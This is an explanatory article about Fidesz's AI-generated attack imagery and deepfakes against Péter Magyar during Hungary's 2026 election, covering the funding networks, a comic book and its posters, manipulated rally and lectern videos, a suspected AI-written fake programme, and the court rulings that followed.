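# Fidesz's AI-generated attack imagery against Péter Magyar in Hungary's 2026 election campaign

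## Background: Orbán, Magyar and the 2026 campaign

Hungary held a parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. During the campaign, the governing party, Fidesz, and several groups close to it published AI-generated imagery, meaning pictures and video that a generative AI model makes or alters, whether or not they are meant to be taken as real. Much of it attacked Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition party Tisza. Tisza won the election with a two-thirds majority, and Magyar became prime minister.

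### The two leaders and the race

Viktor Orbán, the leader of Fidesz, returned to power in 2010 and governed for the next sixteen years. *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (Global Voices, 2026) described him as a far-right nationalist backed by both Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and as one of the few EU leaders reluctant to support Ukraine. His position on Ukraine shaped much of the campaign material.

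Magyar had spent his adult life in Fidesz circles. The Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 reconstructed his career in *Inside the rise of Viktor Orbán’s unexpected challenger*, drawing on interviews with nearly forty people, including Magyar. He became a diplomat at Hungary's mission to the EU in Brussels in 2011, and from 2015 to 2018 he handled the government's dealings with the European Parliament. Back in Budapest, he took senior posts at state-owned companies and ran the Student Loan Centre from 2019. His wife, Judit Varga, became Orbán's justice minister that summer. They announced their divorce in March 2023, and that autumn a club of influential government figures expelled him.

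Magyar broke with Fidesz in February 2024, after an article revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a person who helped cover up child abuse in a care home. On 10 February, Novák and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, both announced that they were leaving public life. The same day, Magyar criticised leading government figures on Facebook and announced that he would give up his state posts. His interview with the YouTube channel Partizán went viral, and according to Global Voices, he launched Tisza the following month.

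This history let Fidesz present Magyar as a turncoat, but made it hard to present him as a man of the old left, because he had given free legal help to people whom the police abused at the 2006 protests against the Socialist-led government.

Tisza entered the last weeks of the campaign ahead. On 1 April the BBC put it at 58 percent and Fidesz at 35, according to Global Voices. Zsuzsanna Szelényi, a former Hungarian MP writing for the think tank CEPA, put Tisza's lead in Politico's poll tracker at 9 to 12 points in late March, with some independent surveys showing as much as 20 points among decided voters. She also cited estimates that Tisza would need 55 percent of the vote for a simple majority of seats, because Fidesz had amended the electoral system more than 30 times and redrawn the constituencies.

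### Media and billboards

Fidesz could spread its message without AI or the internet. In 2018 pro-government businesspeople donated dozens of outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, which now has more than 470, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary’s media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election* (2026). The public broadcaster, also under government control, received about 80 billion forints (€207 million) in the first half of 2025. The government is the country's largest advertiser, and up to 90 percent of state advertising spending goes to pro-Fidesz media. The business group of Lőrinc Mészáros, a billionaire close to Orbán, includes the commercial channel TV2, according to bne IntelliNews's *Hungary’s Meszaros Group denies TV2 sale reports* (2026). In the autumn of 2025 Indamedia, a publisher under government influence, took over Blikk, the most-read tabloid.

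In *A propaganda árnyalatai*, Bódi, Horváth and Szávai (2026) followed seven news sources on weekdays between 16 March and 10 April and coded 1,828 items in which Hungarian politicians appeared. Politicians and institutions of the governing side appeared 2,057 times, and those of Tisza 1,162 times. Of the 5,271 political storylines recorded, 91.4 percent favoured the government. That percentage is not an estimate of what the average Hungarian saw, because the team set out to study pro-government media and chose six pro-government sources out of seven. One newspaper, Magyar Nemzet, supplied about half of all the pro-government storylines.

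The same study's coders checked every item for AI-made pictures and video, and found that none of the seven sources used them regularly. The established media repeated the accusations in conventional formats, while the AI pictures reached people mostly on the street and on social media.

On the street, Fidesz had friendly suppliers. Ács (2026), in *10+1 év plakáthisztéria Rogán Antal és Balásy Gyula Magyarországán*, described a decade of nationwide poster campaigns, some for the government, some for Fidesz and some for nominally independent groups with an identical message. Companies belonging to the businessman Gyula Balásy produced them under contracts from the state. Balásy's firms received contracts worth more than 350 billion forints in recent years, according to the interviewer to whom he announced in May 2026 that he was giving up his shares, as XpatLoop reported in *Media Mogul in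 Hungary Known as Fidesz 'Poster Boy' Resigns Shares* (2026). (A billion forints was worth between €2.5 million and €2.8 million over this period.)

Mészáros's billboard company, Publimont, received nearly 12 billion forints of public money over five years through Balásy's New Land Media, according to Székely (2026) in *Volt év, amikor bevételeinek több mint harmadát Rogánéktól kapta Mészáros Lőrinc plakátos cége*.

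Fidesz's billboard rules depended on who owned the sites. According to Ács, the party restricted roadside billboards in 2011 because a competitor of Lajos Simicska, then its financial backer, had sites there. It relaxed the rules once the market had changed hands. Simicska later turned against Orbán and lent his sites to the opposition party Jobbik for posters showing Fidesz politicians as thieves, and Fidesz renewed its fight over billboards.

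### The Facebook groups

Fidesz was less confident online. Younger voters leaned towards Tisza, and in 2025 Fidesz began building a two-part network of supporters on Facebook.

The Warriors' Club (Harcosok Klubja, sometimes translated as Fight Club) held its first event on 18 May 2025, with Orbán present, EA WorldView reported. Szelényi says its purpose was to recruit and train supporters as "digital infantry". The Digital Civic Circles followed that summer. According to the news site Telex, in *Fidesz and AI*, Orbán pitched them to people who were tired of fighting online and wanted peace, and he claimed 50,000 members within five days. In practice the circles were Facebook groups whose members amplified the party's messages, and they also held mass rallies billed as anti-war. Most of Fidesz's AI content appears in groups like these, according to Global Voices, which gives no count.

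The company that organised the supposedly civic circles had revenue of 5.6 billion forints in 2025 and would not disclose who had provided it, as HVG reported in *Szinte mindenkit kirúgtak a Fidesz kampányát segítő szervezetektől* (2026). One known source is V-Híd, a railway builder belonging to Mészáros, which gave 1.8 billion forints to the foundation that owns the company.

### NEM: who led it and who paid

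The National Resistance Movement (Nemzeti Ellenállás Mozgalom, NEM) was behind many of the most-watched AI videos. Governing-party politicians, pro-government journalists and influencers founded it in December 2024, according to Telex's *Hungarian pro-goverment movement conducts Europe's most expensive political ad campaign on YouTube* (2025). Its public face was Bence Apáti, a media personality and one of the best-known influencers at Megafon. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, describes Megafon as an organisation that trains, finances and promotes pro-government voices on social media.

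The investigative site Átlátszó examined company records for *Meta, Google take dark money for campaign targeting Ukraine and Hungarian opposition* (2025) and found that Apáti was the sole member of NEM's company, which had a starting capital of about €7,500. The company was registered at a law firm that had once belonged to Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, and the firm let Apáti use the office for free. The company's first accounts showed a balance sheet total of 22 million forints, but in July 2025 it spent around 100 million forints on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube advertisements, not counting hundreds of street posters. By October it had spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube since mid-June, according to an agency report in the Daily Tribune (2025).

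Apáti later sold NEM to the owner of Megafon, the daily Népszava reported. Népszava's *Csaknem minden dolgozójától megvált a DPK rendezvényeit szervező cég* (2026) also describes NEM as an organisation that Orbán personally supported and that ran on billions of forints. NEM had 60 people working on its campaigns before the election. By July 2026, two remained and its website was offline.

Nobody has publicly established where NEM's money came from. Átlátszó asked Apáti whether it was public or came from abroad and got no answer. Telex also asked. *Átnéztük a NER kampánycégeinek beszámolóit* (Pitner, 2026) found billions of forints in the pro-Fidesz campaign companies' 2025 accounts listed as "other income", without the donors' names. The donors identified so far gave to other pro-Fidesz groups. V-Híd gave to the foundation behind the circles, and Direkt36 revealed that a company of László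 Szíjj, whose businesses won very large government contracts, gave 300 million forints to Megafon. It would not be surprising if NEM's money came from similar donors, but that is a guess based on these cases.

Some material came from pages with no visible owner. The best known is the Facebook page Not our war (Nem a mi háborúnk), which the fact-checking site Lakmusz investigated in *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads resembling Fidesz's horrific war video* (2026). It is a proxy page, a social media page that spreads a party's message without carrying the party's name.

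### What the AI tools do

A generative image model is a computer program trained on a very large number of pictures with text descriptions. Training adjusts the program until it can link words to visual patterns, such as the look of a face, a uniform or a rainy street. When a user types a description, the most common type of model starts from random noise and changes it step by step until it becomes a picture that fits the description. The user can also supply a photograph of a real person and ask for that face in a new scene. Video models generate many frames together in the same way, so that the person and the background stay consistent as they move. Other models imitate a voice from a recording.

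AI-generated video needs no camera, actors or film set, and it costs next to nothing. Telex used made-up numbers to illustrate the incentive this creates. If a low-effort fake fools a tenth of the public, and fooling a quarter takes a hundred times the effort, a campaign will make many low-effort fakes.

A deepfake is AI-made video, audio or imagery that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. If it is meant to pass as real, it works by making viewers believe that the event took place. An openly fictional AI film does not rely on that belief. Orbán, for instance, posted a scene in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gives Magyar orders in Hungarian. Daily News Hungary described it as a mix of satire, warning and attack in *Orbán campaigns with AI video*. One of Fidesz's war films included the words "The video is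 an AI video, but the war is really horrible", the BBC reported in *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*. Such films can still mislead through what they imply about the future or a person's character.

Máté Kocsis, who led Fidesz's parliamentary group, posted an AI video of Péter Magyar laughing as he cuts through the fence on the Serbian border. Telex pointed out that the makers gain if viewers think the video is real, if people merely hear that it exists, and even if viewers know it is fake but think Magyar would do something like it. László Palkovics, the government's commissioner for AI, defended such videos by saying that everyone can see they are AI-made. Telex responded by pointing to the comments under the videos, which showed that some people plainly could not.

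### The accusations

The same charges against Magyar recur in the comic book, posters and films, including that he serves Brussels and Kyiv. NEM's billboards in summer 2025 showed him and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky holding Ukrainian flags. The later comic book shows him pretending to stand with Hungarians while secretly working for von der Leyen.

Fidesz alleged that a Tisza government led by Magyar would draw Hungary into Russia's war against Ukraine and impose conscription. The BBC called Fidesz's claims about the war and Magyar's intentions unsubstantiated, and Magyar rejected them.

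The third charge is that Magyar is hiding plans to raise taxes and cut pensions. In 2025 the news site Index published what it presented as an internal Tisza memo on raising income tax. The document appeared to be AI-generated, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Magyar denied the story and won in a court of first instance, but by then government media had repeated it widely. The government went on to send the public a questionnaire, known as a national consultation, on the supposed "Tisza tax". Fidesz also claimed that Magyar would spend pension money on Ukraine, which links this charge to the other two.

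### Main items, mid-2025 to April 2026

| Date | Item | Publisher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | AI video of Ukrainian soldiers dragging a man from his family and beating him to death | Warriors' Club Facebook group | Telex |
| By summer 2025 | AI videos of Magyar cutting the border fence, and looking in a pocket mirror while Budapest's airport collapses | Máté Kocsis | Telex |
| By summer 2025 | AI videos of Magyar as the doll Ken, and in a plastic bathtub on the river Tisza with Zelensky | NEM | Telex |
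| By October 2025 | Further AI videos of Magyar, mostly unlabelled | NEM | Daily Tribune |
| End of December 2025 | Launch of the page Not our war, with nothing but AI videos | Unknown | Lakmusz |
| February 2026 | AI scene of von der Leyen giving Magyar orders | Viktor Orbán | Daily News Hungary |
| By April 2026 | AI war film with a notice that it is AI-made | Fidesz | BBC |
| By April 2026 | Comic book "I, the Two-Faced" and its posters | Fidesz | Global Voices |
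| By April 2026 | Billboards with an AI image of a grinning Zelensky | State-funded advertising sites | CEPA |

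## The comic book "I, the Two-Faced" and the street posters

By March 2026, Hungarian bookshops were selling a comic book about Péter Magyar called *Én, a kétarcú* ("I, the Two-Faced"). Fidesz also used its cover as a poster at bus stops and on billboards. The fullest description is in *Who Owns the Nation?*, Stepanovic's comparison of the poster wars in Hungary and Serbia in the spring of 2026. Stepanovic, a research fellow at iASK, an institute for advanced studies in Hungary, worked mainly by observing posters and graffiti in the two countries.

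### The comic

The cover splits Magyar's face in two. One half carries the EU flag's colors and stars, and the other shows his supposedly authentic Hungarian self. The picture is a literal illustration of *kétarcú* ("two-faced"), an everyday Hungarian insult for a hypocrite.

Stepanovic also recognises the Batman villain Two-Face in it. Two-Face is Harvey Dent, a public prosecutor who turns to crime after an attack disfigures half his face, and Stepanovic treats him as a symbol of a good man corrupted. That fits what Fidesz said about Magyar, who had been one of its own until 2024. But Dent really is divided, and he tosses a coin to decide which half of him acts. In Fidesz's plot, Magyar only pretends to be loyal to Hungarians to hide his work for Ursula von der Leyen.

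In the bubbles on the comic's cover, Magyar "confesses" that he secretly serves Brussels, Ukraine and oil companies. The accusations about Brussels and Ukraine were standard by then, but the one about oil companies was newer. Stepanovic does not say which companies Fidesz meant.

The comic was openly a party product, unlike much of the other material against Magyar, which came from NEM or from pages with no visible owner. Global Voices says Fidesz produced it, and Stepanovic calls it an official element of the party's campaign. Neither account names a publishing house, writer or artist, or gives an exact release date, price or print run.

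The print run matters most in judging the comic's role in the campaign. Fifty thousand sales would have made it a campaign tool in its own right, while a run of a few hundred copies would mainly have been a reason to put up the posters and get some press coverage. We can't tell which it was without sales figures, although the cover must have reached far more people than the pages inside.

Stepanovic admits that a book cover is a puzzling choice for an election poster. A practical explanation is that drivers can understand the whole accusation from the face, the title and the bubbles, without knowing that there is a book. The poster also advertised the comic, and Global Voices reports that this promotion commonly appeared next to Fidesz's other campaign material.

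### What AI contributed

Two sources connect the comic with AI in different ways. Global Voices published Andor Elekes's photograph of the posters at a Budapest bus stop and captioned it that they "were created with AI from the comics". Taken literally, this means that somebody made a comic first and then used AI to turn it into posters, which leaves open how the comic was made. Stepanovic writes that Fidesz had the comic book made with AI assistance, and describes the poster as the comic's cover.

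If the poster is just the cover printed large, making it would not have required a separate AI step. The caption may therefore loosely mean that the artwork as a whole is AI-made, which would agree with Stepanovic. What seems to be Elekes's own description of the photograph mentions a bus stop and a Fidesz poster but not AI. Global Voices probably added the AI claim, and it does not explain the basis for it.

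Stepanovic does not explain her claim either. She makes it in half a sentence, without naming a tool or saying whether it produced the drawings, the text or both. "Assistance" could mean that a model drew every panel from a written description, or that an illustrator used a model to turn photographs of Magyar into drawings and then finished them by hand.

Neither account quotes anyone who worked on the comic, and neither reports that Fidesz confirmed using AI or labelled the book as AI-generated. A missing label would be weak evidence that the comic was made without AI, because Fidesz labelled only some of its AI advertisements, according to Global Voices.

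AI probably played some part in the pictures. Two separate accounts mention its use, and Fidesz was using image models heavily in the same weeks. The extent of its use is unknown, but a credits page, the original files or a statement from the artist would settle it. Checking for common visual errors, such as odd hands or a face that changes from panel to panel, would be less reliable because an illustrator can correct them.

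The comic would not be a deepfake even if an AI model drew every page, because nobody could think a drawing of a man whose face is half an EU flag was a recording of a real event.

### Earlier and parallel posters

Hungarians had seen versions of this accusation on the street for years. Ács writes that they learned whom the governing party wanted them to fear or hate from giant posters on the way to school and work and outside their windows. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, a cartoon campaign before the 2022 election ridiculed then opposition leader Péter Márki-Zay in much the same style as the later one against Magyar.

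The portrayal of the opposition as von der Leyen's servants also predates the comic. In April 2024, two months after Magyar broke with Fidesz, Euronews' *Hungarian government targets former Fidesz ally in elections campaign* (2024) described him as in the firing line and covered government billboards that used this portrayal. Orbán's AI video showing Magyar unable to say no to von der Leyen came almost two years later.

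In July 2025, just after the government completed a public survey on Ukraine's EU membership, posters appeared with caricatures of Magyar and Volodymyr Zelensky. Their slogan was "as alike as two eggs", the Hungarian equivalent of "two peas in a pod" (Yemets and Romanenko, 2025, *Orbán's team launches new ad comparing Zelenskyy and Hungarian opposition leader Magyar*). Telex's *Ukrainian Foreign Ministry* (2025) describes the drawing as two newly hatched chicks and says it suggested that Magyar was "the Hungarian Zelensky". Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi posted a picture of the billboard and commented, "Looks stupid, boring, and unconvincing". He added that the Hungarian government was drawing cartoons when it should have been explaining how it had ruined the economy.

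The sources disagree on who was responsible. Tykhyi blamed the government, while Yemets and Romanenko attributed the posters to Orbán's team. VSquare found that private companies, one of them NEM's, had officially published the campaign showing Magyar and Zelensky holding Ukrainian flags, and that neither the party nor the government had. That campaign also included an animated video, shown on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, in which somebody throws the two men away like rubbish. These accounts are compatible if NEM's company put up the posters and Fidesz benefited, but they do not show who commissioned the drawing of the chicks.

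None of these sources describes the chicks as AI-generated. They call them caricatures and cartoons, and an illustrator could easily have drawn them by hand. If they were hand-drawn, Fidesz's side was already producing this kind of ridicule without AI nine months before the election.

The 2026 posters were more varied. In October 2025, the government launched the National Petition, which asked citizens to declare that they opposed the EU's financial support for Ukraine and utility price increases caused by the war. The petition had no legal force, and Stepanovic sees it as a way to legitimise the government's foreign policy. The accompanying posters presented Magyar as a smug schemer and the governing party as his possible victim.

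On 4 March, Widak (2026), a photographer for the agency NurPhoto, photographed a poster of von der Leyen, Zelensky and Manfred Weber in a Budapest park. Weber probably appeared because he leads the European People's Party, Tisza's group in the European Parliament, since few Hungarian voters would otherwise recognise him. A day later, Widak (2026) wrote in *Campaigning Intensifies Ahead Of The 2026 Hungarian General Election* that Fidesz had "heavily blanketed" the city with billboards of Magyar next to Zelensky and von der Leyen. The area around Parliament had none because the city traditionally keeps it clear of large advertisements.

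AI models generated at least some of these pictures, including the grinning Zelensky on state-funded sites and a billboard of Zelensky, von der Leyen and Weber that the Associated Press photographed. Other posters with the same faces may not be AI-made, since designers can combine photographs of politicians without AI, and Widak's captions do not mention AI.

The campaign's last poster showed Orbán beside the national flag with the slogan *Fogjunk össze a háború ellen!* ("Let us stand together against the war!"). It covered billboards across the country in the final weeks.

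Stepanovic reads the posters as a serial. In her account, the earlier ones introduce Hungary's enemies and their hidden allegiances, the comic openly turns that story into a thriller, and Orbán then appears as the protector. This explains why the last poster could omit any mention of Magyar. Weeks of other posters had already suggested who would bring the war, so Orbán only had to ask people to stand with him.

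Her reading is less convincing as an account of what Fidesz planned. Stepanovic infers the sequence from the posters and does not cite a planning document or a person who designed them. The supposed episodes also overlapped. The posters of Magyar with foreign leaders were up in early March, the comic was already on sale that month, and Global Voices saw it advertised next to other Fidesz material. The campaign may have been planned as a serial, but separate designs on the same theme, displayed at the same time, would have looked much the same to passers-by.

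### The imagined confession

Stepanovic argues that by placing the confessions in Magyar's thought bubbles, Fidesz avoids appearing to make an argument. The viewer seems to get privileged access to the real man behind the public performance, and the accusation looks like a revelation.

The device could well work like this, because comic readers learn to trust thought bubbles. A villain may lie to every other character, but his thought bubbles normally show what he believes. If the character is a real politician, readers may trust the bubbles in the same way without noticing.

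The comic also hides the accuser. If Fidesz says that Magyar works for Brussels, a sceptical voter can ask the party for proof, but it is less obvious whom to ask when the drawn Magyar admits it himself.

The comic also weakens Magyar's denials somewhat. Its premise is that he says one thing in public and thinks another, so anything he says in his defence fits the premise. He could challenge the contents of the supposed Tisza tax memo in court, but an invented thought contains nothing so specific for him to disprove.

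This analysis covers how the poster is built. Observing posters and graffiti cannot show whether voters took it that way. Cartoonists have invented quotes for politicians for centuries, and most adults know that the cartoonist wrote them. Drawing Magyar as a Batman villain makes it even more obvious that the words are invented.

Stepanovic also calls the bubbles speech bubbles in one place and a thought bubble in another, and her argument depends on the difference. A thought bubble can feel like a glimpse into a character's mind, but a villain announcing his plan aloud is a familiar joke, so readers may simply have taken the cover as mockery.

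Political Capital (2026) reported polling in which 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine and Western actors wanted to drag Hungary into war. This suggests that the story of a foreign plot, which the comic and the billboards shared, did not persuade most people. The poll is only a rough check, because the claim was not about Magyar's character, and someone could reject it and still think him a hypocrite. The figure also cannot separate the effect of the posters from that of television, Facebook and other influences.

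Stepanovic convincingly explains how the drawing turns an accusation into a confession, but there is no direct evidence that the drawing changed anybody's mind. If it had an effect, it probably gave people who already distrusted Magyar a memorable picture of what they believed.

### Copies and altered posters

Activists responded by copying the comic's cover, keeping its layout, typeface and colours but replacing Magyar's face with Orbán's. In the speech bubbles, Orbán confessed, "My boss is in the East" and "My god is money, I have no loyalty, only material interest". The first line turned the comic's charge that Magyar had masters in Brussels and Kyiv against Orbán, and the second did the same with its charge about oil companies.

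Stepanovic considers this the most sophisticated reply of the poster war. She reasons that if the same format can make the opposite accusation, it is not evidence for either one. The logic is sound and applies to both politicians. Orbán's closeness to Vladimir Putin was a matter of public record, but a bubble that reads "My boss is in the East" is not further evidence of it.

Stepanovic also suggests that the original loses its power once people have seen the copy. This is harder to accept, because a voter who already suspected Magyar could see the copy and conclude that the other side was making things up. She does not say how many copies there were, who made them or where they hung.

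The alterations to Orbán's own poster were cheaper. Somebody covered the word *háború* ("war") with a printed strip that read *Orbán Viktor*, which changed "Let us stand together against the war!" to "Let us stand together against Viktor Orbán!" and left the rest of the poster, including his face, as it was. According to Stepanovic, this alteration circulated most widely. Other people stuck on Tisza's blue campaign badges or a skull and crossbones referring to Putin, and some taped photographs of war damage over Orbán's cheek. By the end of the campaign, many billboards had several layers of additions.

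People may have been altering posters well before those last weeks. NurPhoto's keywords for Widak's 4 March photograph include "Defaced".

Stepanovic calls the technique antagonistic mirroring, by which she means taking over the governing party's own forms and reversing them. Her Serbian examples show that activists can do this by adding words as well as by replacing them. Students in Serbia had been protesting since a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024 and killed sixteen people. Their slogan was "Students are winning", and the governing party responded with banners reading "Serbia is winning". Activists placed a strip beside one banner with the words "because the students are winning", which turned the party's boast into praise for its opponents.

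A graffito in Belgrade used a pun. The government had been calling the student protesters *ustaše*, after the Croatian fascist movement of the Second World War. The word sounds almost the same as a Serbian verb for rising up. Someone added "and they won" to the insult, so it could be read as "the blockaders rose up and won".

She argues that the dispute in both countries was over who may speak for the nation. "Let us stand together" implies a "we", and Orbán's poster put him at the centre of it. The strip of paper removed him but kept the "we".

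A strip of paper costs almost nothing, and it uses a billboard that the other side has paid for, in a market where companies close to Fidesz controlled more than half of the commercial sites. People also shared photographs of the altered posters online, where Stepanovic believes that ranking systems spread them further because they favour posts that attract reactions. She gives no view counts, so the size of the online audience is unknown.

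Copying the comic also had a drawback, which she partly acknowledges when she writes that the activists worked within their opponent's populist grammar. They accepted that the important question about a politician is which foreign power secretly owns him. They gave a different answer, but this kept the debate on Fidesz's chosen subject and away from hospitals or prices.

Hungarian activists had answered government posters before. In 2015, the government put up posters ostensibly addressed to migrants, with messages such as "If you come to Hungary, you must not take Hungarians' jobs!" According to Szegedi, the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party and the blog Vastagbőr asked the public for 3 million forints for a counter-campaign and received 33 million, then about €100,000. In his view, the counter-campaign made the party the only one to offer a real alternative on migration. The government had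 taken over the message of the far-right party Jobbik.

A party and a blog were behind the 2015 campaign, and a public collection paid for it. In 2026, the main opposition party, Tisza, did not compete with Fidesz on posters. Magyar explained in Daily News Hungary's *48 Days to the election* that Tisza would put up no giant posters: "We don't want a hate campaign, but real conversations with people." He added that the party was running on a few hundred million forints, so it could hardly have matched Fidesz's billboards anyway. Tisza's badges did appear on Orbán's posters, but Stepanovic attributes the alterations to citizens and does not suggest that the party organised them.

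### After the election

Ács reported in June 2026 that political posters had disappeared from the streets three weeks after Magyar took office. Tisza had promised during the campaign to end them permanently, and three of its members of parliament submitted a bill that month. It would limit posters to 15 square metres, ban the giant ones that hang on the fronts of buildings, and prohibit racist, xenophobic, homophobic or hate-inciting advertisements. Local councils would have to ensure that posters breaking the rules were removed by 30 September, and could impose fines of 4 million forints (about €11,000). A drawing of a two-faced politician might not count as incitement to hatred, so a smaller version of the comic's cover might still be legal.

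Later in June, when Orbán had been out of office for weeks, a comic about him appeared too, with him on the cover. The news site Index announced it on 27 June in *Revansra vágytak, megjelent az Én, a nagyarcú* (F. Tóth, Sümegi and colleagues, 2026), an episode of its culture podcast. The comic's title means "I, the Big-Faced", and *nagyarcú* is slang for somebody who is full of himself, so it changes only the first half of the original insult. F. Tóth and colleagues give the motive in their headline, "They wanted revenge", but their announcement does not name the makers or mention whether they used AI.

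## Fabricated statements and altered footage of Magyar

In October 2025, Fidesz politicians published two videos that showed Péter Magyar doing and saying things he had not, and that viewers could mistake for real recordings. In one, he smashes a cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán on stage. In the other, he stands at a lectern and says that some pensions should be taxed.

### The cardboard Orbán

Magyar had taken a life-sized cardboard cutout of Orbán on stage at some of his rallies. Someone used AI to add a sequence to genuine footage of one of these rallies, in which he breaks up the cutout near the edge of the stage, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025).

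Balázs Németh showed the result on Warriors' Hour, a daily interview programme he hosted while serving as spokesman for Fidesz's parliamentary group. He was interviewing Boglárka Futó, a journalist at the pro-government channel Hír TV, about Magyar. Németh smiled as he told the programme's viewers that he was about to play an AI-generated video.

On 13 October the parliamentary group posted an excerpt on Facebook with the comment "Péter Magyar's nerves are wearing thin." The group had edited it so that Németh and Futó seemed to be discussing a real recording, and the post did not mention AI. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI-alapú manipuláció*, Political Capital's study of AI in the campaign, that the video had 239,000 plays, which can include several by the same person.

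The editing is the most damaging part for Fidesz. Its parliamentary group took a programme in which the group's own spokesman had warned viewers about the AI sequence, and posted a version without the warning. Whoever made the sequence may have meant it as a joke for people who were in on it, but the missing warning is hard to explain as a forgotten label. Németh had himself complained that summer about AI-generated political fakes flooding the internet.

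His announcement is also the simplest proof that the scene is fake, since it came from Fidesz's side. Telex concluded in its analysis, a week after the post, that the footage had been manipulated. The news agency AFP reached the same conclusion in a fact check on 17 November, five weeks after the post.

Telex considered that the clip went further than earlier AI videos because it altered a real event. Viewers who vaguely remembered the cardboard cutout of Orbán from the news would have recognised the scene. Anyone who checked whether Magyar had appeared with it would have found that he had, and might have looked no further.

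Other Fidesz politicians did disclose their use of AI. Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of the prime minister's office, posted a television excerpt that cut to an AI-generated Magyar raging at a computer. The words "AI-generated video" appeared in the video itself.

Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director and campaign chief, posted an AI video of a Tisza activist sending people away to Fidesz's booth. When Telex asked why it had no label, his office sent a screenshot of one. The small "MI-infó" tag (MI is Hungarian for AI) appeared in Facebook's mobile app but not in a web browser. Browser users saw a note that the audio was "original", which on Facebook only means it does not come from another video. Someone unfamiliar with the site could have taken this to mean the conversation was real.

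According to AFP, the government held that such content was acceptable if it was properly labeled. The cardboard clip lacked a proper label.

### The lectern video

On 28 October, Balázs Orbán, who is not related to the prime minister, posted a 38-second video on Facebook. In it, Magyar seems to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions need to be taxed, as Komuves (2025) reported for Reuters in *Hungary’s opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video*. The video had about 500,000 plays.

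Reuters reported that the video had no AI label but did not say whether it had checked the mobile app, where Balázs Orbán's earlier label had been visible. Even if the app showed a label, browser users would have had no warning.

According to Demény and colleagues, the sentences were real remarks by other people with at most loose ties to Tisza. The study does not name these people. The maker had to collect their remarks and then make Magyar appear to deliver them as a speech. The result fits the definition of a deepfake even if every sentence is a genuine quotation, because Magyar never said any of them.

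Balázs Orbán did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Magyar announced a criminal complaint, and Balázs Orbán responded on Facebook by accusing him of wanting to "silence those who uncover their real intentions", implying that the remarks in the video were Tisza's hidden policy.

That defence only works if the original speakers spoke for Tisza. Had Balázs Orbán quoted them by name, viewers could have judged how close each one was to the party. An outside economist's view that pensions are too generous is weak evidence of what a Tisza government would do, but the same statement from the party leader at a lectern would be conclusive. The deepfake presented outsiders' statements as Magyar's own and left out the names that would have shown they weren't his.

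Pro-government newspapers had already been making a similar case. In August, Magyar Nemzet's *Unmasked* (2025) collected remarks that supposedly exposed Tisza's plans for higher taxes. It described the economist Mária Zita Petschnig as a "program writer and Tisza speaker" and cited her comments as evidence of coming austerity.

Other remarks came from people closer to the party. At a forum in Etyek, Áron Dálnoki, whom the pro-government press described as the coordinator of Tisza's economic working group, raised his hand in favour of a multi-bracket income tax. Zoltán Tarr, a vice-president of Tisza, told the same audience that the subject could not be discussed yet. Magyar Nemzet quoted him as saying, "Elections must be won, and after that anything is possible."

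Magyar Nemzet is partisan, but if it quoted Tarr fairly, Fidesz had good reason to ask what Tisza intended to do about income tax. However, a show of hands on tax brackets is not evidence of a plan to cut pensions.

Misquoting Tisza's politicians did not require AI either. István Kapitány of Tisza had said that if the party won, he wanted a leadership culture in which it would communicate its goals and achieve them. According to Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*, somebody cut the statement in half so that he seemed to say he would reveal Tisza's goals only after winning. A fact-checker can expose a cut like that by playing the full recording. The lectern video is harder to refute because no fuller recording of the speech exists. A fact-checker has to find out where each sentence came from or prove that Magyar never gave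 the speech.

### The memo and the 600 pages

The tax accusation rested on two documents that Index published as Tisza's. One was an income-tax memo dated 17 July 2025 and titled "Memorandum for the Leadership of the Tisza Party". Index admitted that it could not verify the memo, which had no official header, stamp or handwritten signature, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Leaked Memo Reveals Tisza Party's Plan of Painful PIT Hike* (2025). It published the story anyway, saying that sources familiar with Tisza's plans had confirmed that the party was considering several tax brackets.

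In November, Index published an article without a named author that presented about 600 pages as Tisza's economic programme. Under the measures, beer prices would rise by 50 to 60 percent and a packet of cigarettes would cost up to 4,500 forints, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025). Landlords would pay 20 percent tax on the rent from an average flat, and people selling property could pay 40 percent. The measures also included an extra tax on pets, which the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) called absurd.

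Magyar Nemzet said that several signatures authenticated the chapters. The memo had no such signatures, so whoever produced the longer document may have learned from the earlier criticism.

Viktor Orbán was using the document in his campaign about a week later. He said it would take 1,300 billion forints from families and 3,700 billion from businesses, and that the 600 pages belonged on the "left-wing trash heap of Hungarian history", as quoted in Magyar Nemzet's *PM Orban Finds One Good Thing About the Tisza Party’s Austerity Package* (2025).

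EDMO describes the programme as AI-written. The most specific evidence is Magyar's statement that the court had found "hallucinated" references in the Index article, meaning citations of sources that do not exist. Language models often produce these because they generate text that looks like a citation without checking that the source exists. A careless human forger could also invent sources, so fake references strongly suggest AI use but don't prove it.

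AI would also explain the length. A person would need months to write 600 pages of tax policy, but a language model can produce them in an afternoon. Few readers would expect anyone to forge something so long.

### What the courts decided

Much of the early news about the rulings came from Magyar's Facebook posts, which made the results sound more clear-cut than they were. According to XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025), he wrote on 27 November 2025 that a court had found that Magyar Nemzet, Index and the tabloid Ripost had lied about the memo. But the correction he quoted was for Ripost and Magyar Nemzet to publish, not Index.

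Index had won its own case over the memo in September, when the Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled that the article was opinion and needed no correction. The Budapest Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in December and ordered a new hearing. The Metropolitan Court then ordered Index to publish a correction, according to Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*.

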